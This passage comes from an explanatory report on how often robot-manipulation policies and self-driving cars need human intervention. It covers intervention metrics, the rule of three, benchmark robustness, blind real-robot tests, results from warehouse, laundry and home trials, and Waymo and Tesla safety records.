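The company's headline comparison is 124 tasks an hour against 19. More than half of that difference comes from the training data, since π0.5 reached 79 tasks an hour when it was also trained on play and cyclic recordings. Ordinary demonstrations stop at the first success, so they contain few of the awkward starting positions that build up over an hour.

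Even the best result is far from unattended work. An MTBI of 137.4 seconds means about 26 interventions per hour, or 210 per eight-hour shift. The robot made about 150 attempts and failed about 26 of them, so every failed cycle evidently counted as an intervention. That rule is stricter than the worked example's, where the robot recovered from half its failures without help. The developer ran the test itself, and the real-robot figures come from one hour per model on one task.

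The company also tested its model on three simulated tasks, with and without a method that speeds up the demonstrations wherever the arm moves through free space. The faster version completed 572.6 tasks an hour instead of 250.5, with almost the same success rate, but its MTBI fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds. Judging by these averages, interventions rose from about 50 to 92 an hour, while the number of successful tasks per intervention rose slightly, from about five to six. A factory would prefer the fast version if it pays for each intervention, but the slow one if it wants to leave the robot alone for as long as possible.

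The simulated results also show that MTBI can be misleading by itself. The time limit was 15 seconds for two of the tasks and 30 for the third, so a robot that never moved would have an average MTBI of 20 seconds. GR00T N1.5 with ordinary fine-tuning completed 1.2 tasks an hour, but its MTBI was 20.4 seconds, so someone who compared only the MTBIs might think it was about half as good as Habilis-β.

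### The rule of three

How long does a robot have to run without failing before its owner can trust it? Suppose it fails with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, n has to be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

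The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, which is 20 hours at 150 an hour. Showing that it fails less than once in a million takes three million attempts, or more than two years of work around the clock (20,000 hours). If the robot fails once along the way, the number of attempts required rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

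The calculation assumes that the test attempts resemble the job. Three thousand picks of the same carton under the same lighting provide no evidence about how well the robot handles towels. The calculation also assumes that the policy stays the same, so strictly speaking the count starts again after each retraining. Developers who retrain a policy every week would need a large fleet to accumulate 20,000 hours on one version.

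*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is the classic calculation of how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. It used the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was lower. That would take a test fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If deaths did occur, estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

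Reported injuries were far more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the equivalent test for injuries takes about two months. But a self-driving car's injury rate may not predict its death rate. Human drivers had roughly 70 reported injuries for every death, and a machine may not have the same ratio because it makes different mistakes. For example, a car that avoids nearly all minor bumps might still fail to recognise a pedestrian lying in the road.

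For a robot arm, a low rate of dropped items is even weaker evidence that the arm won't injure someone. Dropped items mostly come from bad grasps. For the arm to injure someone, a person has to be within reach, the policy has to keep moving the arm anyway, and any limit on force has to fail. Training the robot to grasp better doesn't change any of these conditions, and training it to move faster makes a collision worse. If nobody came near the arm during 3,000 perfect picks, the owner has learned nothing about how it behaves near people.

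### High scores in simulation

A simulated test covers only the conditions programmed into it. LIBERO, one of the most widely used benchmarks for VLAs, is a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* lists several models that score above 98% on it. The small differences between their scores could come from the random seed or the choice of which saved version of each model to test.

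In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models that had done well on LIBERO, changing one condition at a time. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of the open model OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% when they moved the camera and to 37.2% when they changed the arm's starting pose. Under the same two changes, π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% and 6.6%. Changes in lighting lowered scores less, partly because many of the models also had a camera on the wrist, whose close-up view stays fairly stable. Camera position and starting pose both change in ordinary use, such as when someone knocks the camera stand or the arm begins a task from wherever it finished the previous one.

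Rewording the instructions seemed to do little harm, so Fei and colleagues tried removing them. On one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without instructions. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and the success rate dropped almost to zero. The robot still tended to go for the original object. It had apparently learned which movement went with which scene, and a standard LIBERO score could not show this.

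Newer models perform better under changed conditions. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested one that scored 96.75% on LIBERO and, without further training, 80.03% across the 10,030 altered versions in LIBERO-Plus. Its failure rate was still about six times as high on the altered versions. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that expresses movements in a local frame of reference instead of one fixed to the room. The policy scored 98.3% with altered lighting, but only 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% with a new starting pose.

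### Blind tests on real robots

Real-robot tests are most useful when the person scoring does not know whose policy is running. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) set up such a test at seven universities, all with the same type of arm. An evaluator chose any task and scene, ran two unnamed policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, and recorded how far each got and which was better. The evaluators made 612 comparisons among seven policies and also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts.

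The seven policies coped fairly well with different rooms, lighting and camera positions. They were most reliable at picking up and placing objects, pushing things, and simple opening and closing. They often failed at wiping, scooping, folding cloth and tasks with several steps, and some froze. The strongest policy moved even when instructed to do nothing. All seven date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their weak points are probably a better guide to current policies than their exact scores.

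Atreya and colleagues also found that a conventional test, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy, reproduced the ranking from all 4,284 attempts much less reliably than their blind comparisons did. This check favours RoboArena somewhat, because its comparisons used the same tasks as the full ranking and the conventional test did not. RoboArena also depends on volunteers. According to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams did not finish the evaluations they had taken on, and the public leaderboard now marks entries that rest on few comparisons.

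A buyer cannot tell from a ranking how much help the top policy needs, because a policy can outrank most others and still fail most of the time. NVIDIA reports that policies rank in much the same order on its simulated benchmark RoboLab as on RoboArena, but π0 succeeded in only 27 of 420 attempts on one set of RoboLab tasks.

In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) measured speed as well as success. His company, Positronic Robotics, had four policies move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one container to another with the same arm. All four had trained on the same 13 hours of demonstrations. The software chose at random which policy ran next, and the operator, who did not know which policy was running, could intervene only to stop the robot for safety.

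Which model did best depended on the measure. GR00T N1.6 completed the largest share of items within 30 seconds, at 51%, while π0.5 had the best average speed relative to a person steering the arm. A much smaller policy called ACT was the most likely to beat that person on a single item, although it was slower overall. Both π0.5 and GR00T took about seven times as long per item as the person, and no test showed a clear difference between them. Steering the arm is also much slower than working by hand. Positronic's launch post, *Introducing PhAIL*, reports 1,331 items an hour for a person working by hand, 330 for a person steering the arm and 64 for π0.5, which ran for an average of four minutes between failures or assists.

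Small changes in the setup mattered as much as the choice of policy. Moving the camera and container from opposite sides to the same side changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 percentage points. Arkhangelskiy calculates that measuring one policy's success rate to within five points takes about 380 attempts, and detecting a five-point difference between two policies takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of attempts.

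He suggests comparing completion times instead of successes. For each policy, the tester plots the share of items finished by each point in time, treating permanently lost items as taking infinitely long. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between two policies' curves. The test distinguished ACT from each of the two leading policies with 25 to 30 runs per object. However, it shows only that two policies differ. When the curves cross, the better choice depends on whether the buyer cares more about getting fast successes or avoiding very slow ones.

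### Checking a demonstration

Most people first see a new robot in a company video, which comes with no trial counts at all. These questions help to judge one:

- Was anyone steering? A remote operator need not appear in the picture. A person may also have chosen the steps, as in Physical Intelligence's espresso run.
- Does the film run without cuts? An editor can remove a rescue in a second.
- Is it playing at normal speed? People, running water or a clock in the background give it away. Epoch AI, a research institute that has assessed what robots can do, puts them at typically 3 to 10 times slower than humans.
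- How many attempts did the company film? A policy that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten takes.
- Who put things back between attempts? If the robot repeats a task, look for whether the objects start in the same neat positions each time.
- Had it trained in this room, with these objects? Epoch AI advises against assuming transfer unless the developer shows it explicitly.
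- Who counted the failures, and by what rule? It matters whether the scorer worked for the company and knew which policy was running, how long the robot had before a timeout, and whether a two-second nudge from an operator counted as an intervention.

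## Results in warehouses, factories and homes

Company videos are also the main public evidence on how well robots do real jobs. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed this evidence for 14 tasks. They took the best robot for each task, whatever its shape, and excluded machines that follow a script or a remote operator. They considered reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and gave each task one of five grades.

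| Grade | What it means | Tasks with this grade in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | robots have shown only fragments of the task | assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | single skills work, under severe constraints | connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
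| Validated in lab | most of the skills work fairly reliably in a controlled setting | sorting packages on a conveyor, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | robots do real work in a limited area or role | carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | robots do the work commercially, at a profit and to the required safety and quality standards | picking and placing varied items, working underwater |

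A grade reflects how close a task is to commercial use, which is only loosely related to how much help the robots need. A robot in production may still need human help several times a shift. Most of the numbers behind the grades come from the companies that make the robots, although Rivière and Denain checked speeds against the footage where they could and interviewed roboticists.

### Warehouses

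Picking and placing is the only manipulation task with the top grade. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes items out of storage pods and stows others in them. It handles books, bottles and bags of Skittles at close to human speed, and calls a person in the rare cases where it cannot handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to each container.

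Based on their interviews, Rivière and Denain estimate that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. This is informed opinion rather than a measured intervention rate. At 150 items an hour, a robot that is 99% reliable would fail every 40 minutes, and one that is 99.9% reliable would fail about every seven hours. Both machines are built for one kind of job, and Vulcan works in a zone that people do not enter. They show what a robot can do when engineers arrange the space around it, but they are weak evidence for end-to-end learning.

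Nomagic, a Polish company, told Fortune that a vision-language-action (VLA) model in its customers' warehouses had roughly halved the number of times its robots caused a stop that needed a person, according to The Next Web's *Nomagic’s warehouse robots got an AI brain*. This is the company's own claim and comes without a starting rate, so the drop could be from one stop an hour to one every two hours, or from one a day to one every two days. The difference matters because, by the reasoning of Nomagic's chief scientist, Markus Wulfmeier, a robot that needs help once an hour is not worth having. The founder of the first customer, the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron, says the robots now work through nights and Sundays, though someone may still be on call.

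Nomagic concedes that its VLA does not reach 99.9% success by itself. Conventional software surrounds the model, catches its errors and enforces safety limits, so the system customers rely on is part learned policy and part conventional pipeline. The company also trains on its own robots' work, which amounts to millions of successful picks a month, including two million for the fashion retailer Zalando.

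Packing an order is harder than picking an item because the robot has to handle flexible bags and work with other machines. Ultra, an American company, uses Physical Intelligence's π0.6 for this in its customers' warehouses. Ultra's account for Physical Intelligence (2026) includes an unbroken film of a full shift "at 96.4% autonomy". If this is a share of working time, remote staff were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If it is a share of items, then at 150 items an hour they stepped in about every 11 minutes. Either result would be impressive for a job that Ultra says older methods could never automate, but both require a remote team throughout the shift. The team's corrections help train the next model.

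By October 2026, Physical Intelligence had a wider range of users. In Utah, a wheel loader run by a company called Actor was filling dump trucks on a commercial job "without any operator inside the machine", though someone may have been watching from outside. Almond, a start-up in San Francisco, had its two-armed robot smoothing spacers for more robots of the same type after four days with Physical Intelligence's new service. Most of the robots received their commands over the internet, and some had connection problems, which would not stop a robot that carries its own computer.

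*Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that Physical Intelligence, the model's developer, has no revenue, according to Bloomberg's sources. Ultra says its own robots earn money, so some customers evidently pay for packed orders, but we don't yet know what they would pay for the model alone.

### Factories and laundries

Figure 02 is the best-documented humanoid in a factory because BMW, its customer, has also published numbers. BMW used it for ten months in 2025 at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, to fetch sheet-metal parts and position them for welding. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, BMW counted more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW also changed the factory to suit the robot, adding safety barriers and partitions and improving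 5G coverage. The parts count doesn't measure how often a worker had to free the machine or straighten a part.

*Figure AI*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, reports that 40 of the newer Figure 03 robots have since started work at the plant. It also says that Figure learned the most about reliability from the forearm and wrist electronics. If so, some of the help that working robots need is repair, and training a better policy does little to reduce it.

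Package sorting has progressed faster. In February, the evidence available to Rivière and Denain was an hour-long uncut film of a Figure humanoid, with a claimed accuracy of 95% and a pace about a quarter of an average worker's. In May, Figure streamed the job live for some 81 hours, and its robots reportedly sorted more than 100,000 packages, or about one every three seconds. New Market Pitch's *How's Figure AI doing these days?* gives these numbers and cites a Business Insider report that a robot lost a ten-hour race against an intern by 192 packages out of nearly 13,000. The numbers are second-hand and the site is not a strong source. A live stream is harder to edit than a film, but viewers cannot check every label or see who attends to the robots off camera.

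In laundries, Dyna Robotics has the longest run without human help. Its DYNA-1 model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no interventions, at about 60% of human speed and with a 99.4% success rate. Rivière and Denain report these figures, which come from the company. The success rate implies that about five napkins were folded badly, but nobody stepped in because a badly folded napkin does not keep the robot from folding the next one. By the rule of three, 24 hours without an intervention is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every eight hours.

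Dyna's commercial work is larger than its test but less well documented. At Monster Laundry, Dyna folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check, leaving up to 2,000 for somebody to refold. The total averages about 90 towels an hour around the clock, compared with 35 napkins an hour in the test, so Dyna either used several robots or had become much faster. The pass rate includes any towels that a person helped to finish, so it doesn't establish that the system ran without intervention at the laundry, as it had in the test.

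Weave, another partner of Physical Intelligence, uses robots to fold mixed clothing at a San Francisco laundromat, where remote specialists step in to get the folds right. According to Weave's own count in the Physical Intelligence post, interventions per load fell by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42% when its recordings were added to the pretraining of π0.6. The chart's scale runs to 20 interventions per load, so the robots probably still needed several per load after the drop. Both versions were π0.6, which suggests that the improvement came from the added recordings of the job.

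Figure's humanoids also fold towels. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* says the folding policy maps images and language directly to motor control, without an explicit model of the towel. If the robot picks up several towels at once, it puts the extra ones back.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Objects and layouts vary more in homes, where people buy new bedding and move the sofa, than in a laundry, where a robot can handle the same towels every day. On 17 September 2026, Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test how its new model, Helix 2.5, handles this variation. Nobody had collected data in these homes or adjusted the model to them. Figure calls the test "zero-shot", but only the homes and objects were new to the robot. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* points out that it had trained on the same three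 chores elsewhere.

| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the bed | pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, duvet smooth | one minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 67% |
| Folding towels | each towel folded with its four corners within about an inch of each other | three minutes per towel | 62% |
| Tidying the living room | all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | one minute per toy | 40% |

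The rates come from NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*. Figure set strict rules in advance, giving no partial credit and counting any run in which a person stepped in for safety as a failure, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). The scoring was blind, and the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials overall, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). If the trials were independent, the margin of error would be about five points either way, but it is probably wider because many trials shared a home. Figure ran the test itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has peer-reviewed the results.

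Figure attributes the improvement to Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday things. The company trained a second policy with the same architecture and the same recordings of the three chores, but without Index, and it succeeded in 9% of trials. The comparison isolates the effect of Index well, but its baseline is low because the second policy started from random weights. Most developers, including Figure with Helix 02, start from a pretrained vision-language model. In Xiaomi's household tests, a policy that started from such a model but skipped the large first stage of action training scored 26%. Comparing Index with a vision-language model would show more clearly what the videos add to current practice.

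Much of the human work has also shifted to recording the videos. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports 16 million uploads and over 44,000 people using its recording app each week. 腾讯科技 reports a current rate of about 35 minutes of new video every second, which would take about 2,100 people recording at once. In return, 爱范儿 reports, Helix 2.5 needed half as much task data as Helix 02 to reach the success rate the older model had achieved at a single familiar site.

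People also helped during the trials by scattering the toys, resetting the rooms and standing ready to stop the robot. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a film in which a person hands the robot its basket. The robot misses the last object, then tries again from another angle and gets it. Folding four towels takes more than five minutes.

The owner of a robot that finishes 56% of its chores must still do the rest. 1X, a competitor, plans to let buyers of its NEO robot book remote experts for tasks that the robot cannot yet do. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites a much lower success rate of about 12% from Stanford's AI Index. That figure appeared five months before Helix 2.5 and comes from a different test, so the difference between the two rates does not measure progress.

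### The air fryer

Helix 2.5 performed familiar chores in new homes. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, was meant to attempt chores for which it had no demonstrations.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on recordings of very uneven quality, including failures and attempts by earlier models. Each recording is labelled with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and the segments in which the robot made a mistake. When the robot performs a task, the model's input specifies a fast, high-quality run without mistakes. This extends RECAP's use of labels to select good behaviour. The input can also include an image, generated by a separate model, of how the scene should look after the current step.

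By the company's own measurements, this single model performs as well as the specialist policies that RECAP produced for laundry, espresso and boxes. It also folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which there were no folding recordings. It succeeded 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Human operators with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience did about as well on their first attempts with those arms.

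Loading a sweet potato into an air fryer was a harder test. Given only that instruction, the robot made some false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that after several coached runs, the developers trained a higher-level policy on the spoken instructions, and the robot could then do the task without a coach. Nobody had to steer the arms at any point. The spoken help came during training, whereas in the espresso run it came on the job.

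The novelty of the task is disputed. Physical Intelligence searched its data and found two episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, plus some recordings from DROID, a public dataset. It calls these quite different from what its robot did. The Decoder found that the DROID video shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. Physical Intelligence concedes that with so much data it can hardly establish which tasks are truly new. It argues, however, that generalisation means recombining familiar pieces, and that the difference doesn't matter in practice.

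That answer is reasonable for someone who wants to use the robot, as long as the task works, but the difference matters to someone deciding whether to stop watching it. If success depends on a similar recording somewhere in the data, an owner cannot know in advance which appliances are safe to leave to the robot. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes Lucy Shi, one of the researchers, as saying it is "very hard to track down" where the model's knowledge comes from or where it will fail.

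### Why robots still need rescuing

Weak transfer is the most common limit in the Rivière and Denain assessment. In Physical Intelligence's videos of a robot unlocking a door and a lockbox, the robot turns the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on those particular locks. A change in the state of an object can be as hard for a robot as a change of room. Google DeepMind's shoe-lacing robot succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, but 40% of the time on a messy version after 3,000. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for over six months, with remote operators taking over in many unusual cases.

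Robots that move through buildings are ahead of robots that handle things because handling requires precision and contact, which also make grasping harder than walking to learn in simulation. One system that Rivière and Denain cite inserted four kinds of rigid connector without failing, but took 27 seconds for each. They found no robot that had attempted the whole job of cabling a PC, where the cables bend and the case blocks the view. Touch may matter less than people expected. Holson, who wrote the list of hard chores, told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had assumed turning a key required force sensing until he learned that Physical Intelligence's robots do it by vision alone. They still take about five times as long as a person, and the company's success rate across his list averaged around 52%.

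Small error rates compound over long tasks. Helix 2.5 tidied the living room in 40% of trials, each with about 14 toys. If success with each toy was independent, the robot must have handled about 94% of them correctly, since 0.94¹⁴ is roughly 0.4. To finish the room in 99% of trials, it would have to succeed with 99.93% of toys, cutting failures from one toy in 16 to one in 1,400. The 94% estimate is probably slightly low, since some runs may have failed because time ran out or a person stopped the robot for safety.

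A person has to intervene when the robot makes a mistake it cannot undo. The robot can refold a badly folded towel or pick up a toy it has dropped. But food keeps cooking while the robot tries again, which is one reason Rivière and Denain give cooking the lowest grade. A torn trash bag also leaves a mess that the robot has not learned to clean up. The successful laundry robots therefore benefit from working with cloth as well as from their training.

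### Where intervention has fallen

The clearest reductions in human intervention come from robots that repeat one kind of job and learn from recordings of that same job. Nomagic trains on its own picks, and Weave halved its interventions by adding data from its own laundry to the training set. In both cases a failed attempt usually wastes a few seconds, and conventional software or a person at a screen can catch it. At Amazon and BMW, barriers or closed zones also keep people away from the robots, so fewer situations require someone to step in.

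Broad pretraining has reduced the number of demonstrations needed at each new site, as Helix 2.5 shows, and allowed π0.7 to replace some steering with spoken advice. Neither result means that robots need less supervision on the job. Among these results, only Dyna's napkin run explicitly reported zero interventions, and that was the company's own count from a one-day run with one kind of object.

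## Self-driving cars as a test of reduced supervision

Cars have driven themselves for far more hours than any robot arm has worked unsupervised. By June 2026 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver, according to its own safety page. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is over 13 million hours, compared with the 1,250 hours that BMW counted for its humanoid. The record is also unusually public. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles.

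Companies have also removed the driver in different ways. Waymo built cars with many kinds of sensors and launched them without drivers in one city after another. Tesla sold a camera-based system to ordinary owners, who had to supervise it, and only later ran cars with nobody inside to take over. The lessons for other robots are limited, because a car has to avoid touching things and can usually stop when in difficulty, whereas a robot arm has to touch things to do its job.

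### From a steering angle to a whole drive

Modern work on end-to-end driving begins with a network at the chip maker NVIDIA that did much the same job as ALVINN. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained it to turn raw pixels from one front camera into steering commands, using only the human driver's steering angle as the training signal. They expected this approach to perform better than a pipeline that detected lane markings first.

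NVIDIA's engineers also collected the examples of recovery that Pomerleau had called for, without driving badly. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) explains that cameras mounted to the left and right of the centre recorded what the road would look like from a car that had drifted. The engineers paired those pictures with steering that led back to the middle of the lane.

Bojarski and colleagues also published an intervention measure. They charged the network six seconds for every takeover:

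autonomy = 1 − (interventions × 6 seconds) / driving time

On a typical drive in New Jersey, the result was about 98%, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. That works out to 12 takeovers an hour, or one every five minutes, for a network that only steered.

Tesla's system for customers is called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Version 12 reached customers in early 2024. Tesla said in the release notes that a single end-to-end network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written C++. According to NHTSA, as quoted in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the system relies only on cameras. Tesla's robotaxis run an unsupervised version.

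Wayve, a British company, has worked on end-to-end driving since its early days. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), its researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a car to follow a lane, and the reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over. Wayve has since moved to large networks trained on driving data from many places, and it licenses this software to carmakers. Nissan announced in 2025 that it would use the software from its 2027 financial year, in a system that still needs an attentive driver.

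In December 2025, Waymo described an architecture that combines end-to-end learning with features of a modular system. Its large learned components pass each other lists of numbers that no engineer specified, and training can send errors back through all of them. The model also produces a readable description of objects and road layout, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. Calling Tesla "end-to-end" and Waymo "modular" therefore exaggerates the difference in how they learn. The companies differ more clearly in their sensors and in how much independent checking each has described.

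### Four ways to keep a person involved

News reports often call all of these arrangements "supervised" or "autonomous", but they leave people with very different jobs.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Who has to notice trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who must watch | sits at the wheel, ready to take over at any moment | the driver | FSD (Supervised) in customers' cars |
| Safety monitor | an employee rides along and can stop the car or call for help | the monitor and the software | early Tesla robotaxis in Austin |
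| Remote assistance | answers a question or suggests what to do, while the software keeps driving | mainly the software | Waymo |
| Remote driving | steers and brakes from elsewhere | the software or someone at the scene | Tesla, for moving stuck robotaxis |

On the industry's automation scale, a Level 2 system needs a driver to watch it. A Level 4 car does all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions. It can still receive remote help, so its level is a poor guide to how much work remains for people. Human supervision can also fail. In 2018, a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away.

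Remote advice can turn a correct decision into a wrong one. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The software prompted a remote agent in Michigan to confirm whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the agent's mistake was not unusual.

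Remote driving adds a person who has to control a moving car through a screen. In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin would not move, and the safety monitor asked the remote team for help, according to Samaa TV (2026). The teleoperator drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and someone went to hospital with a minor injury. Another teleoperator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026. Both speeds come from Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a blog run by a seller of car accessories. Motorhead (2026) counts five reports in which teleoperators intervened in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a hostile reading of NHTSA's files.

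### Who runs what in late 2026

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It operates in 15 US markets and earlier in the year reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). Waymo gives few details about its fleets, but Bloomberg estimates that the largest are in San Francisco, with over 1,200 cars, and Los Angeles, with over 900 (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). Data from California's regulator are firmer and show that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

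Tesla had far less driverless experience but was adding it quickly. In July it claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026). By 18 October the total was 3.1 million, about two thirds of it in Austin and the rest in Dallas, Houston, Orlando, Tampa and Miami. These numbers come from Tesla's own safety report, summarised in Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). The total excludes rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a person still sits at the wheel (TecnoAndroid, *Robotaxi Tesla*, 2026).

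In September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, first in Austin and from 19 November in Dallas. On 17 or 18 November Tesla had 1,507 robotaxis on the Texas register of driverless vehicles and Waymo had 1,321, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether this included supervised miles, so 3.1 million remains the better-defined figure.

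The supervised fleet is far larger. NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility covers 3.2 million Teslas, whose owners are supposed to watch the road.

### Crash rates and what they are compared with

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Its study *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have told the police. Only 22% of 736 reports met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles.

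| Record | Crashes counted | Driverless rate per million miles | Human rate used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS on Waymo, 2021–2024 | likely to reach the police | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | an airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Tesla via Tesla Mag, January to October 2026 | injury, with the robotaxi making first contact | 0 | 2.9 |

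(The first row's rates and Tesla's human rate follow from the published counts and percentages.)

Waymo's advantage holds up against several objections. The human injury rate used for comparison is adjusted upward because drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has a driver. But airbags deploy whether or not the seats are occupied, and crashes that deployed them were also 82% rarer. The serious-injury comparison doesn't correct for human underreporting, which if anything understates Waymo's advantage. That comparison rests on about three Waymo crashes, against 58 expected for human drivers, and it could shift a little because Waymo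 marks a case as unknown until it has the police report.

Estimates of Waymo's safety depend on which human drivers its cars are compared with. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark, while IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two figures cover different types of crashes and different years, and they use different baselines because Waymo adjusts the city's average for the streets where its cars spend most of their time. The adjustment is sensible, since a taxi spends more time downtown than a commuter does, but the result then depends on the model used to make it. Waymo's researchers have published their method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* and release the list of crashes so that others can repeat the calculation.

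Fortune (2026) reported that David Zipper of MIT's Mobility Initiative wrote in February that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. The IIHS study weakens that objection only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage in a form that IIHS could use. Deaths remain the hardest outcome to judge. Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million death-free miles in the RAND calculation, but the company counts deaths together with serious injuries on its safety page.

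Tesla's record of no injury crashes in 3.1 million miles is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than Waymo's. By the rule of three, it is compatible with a true rate of up to about one per million miles, which would be worse than Waymo's. Tesla also reports hitting no pedestrians or cyclists, but it estimates that human drivers would have hit only 0.52 over that distance, so an average driver would have had a 59% chance of hitting none.

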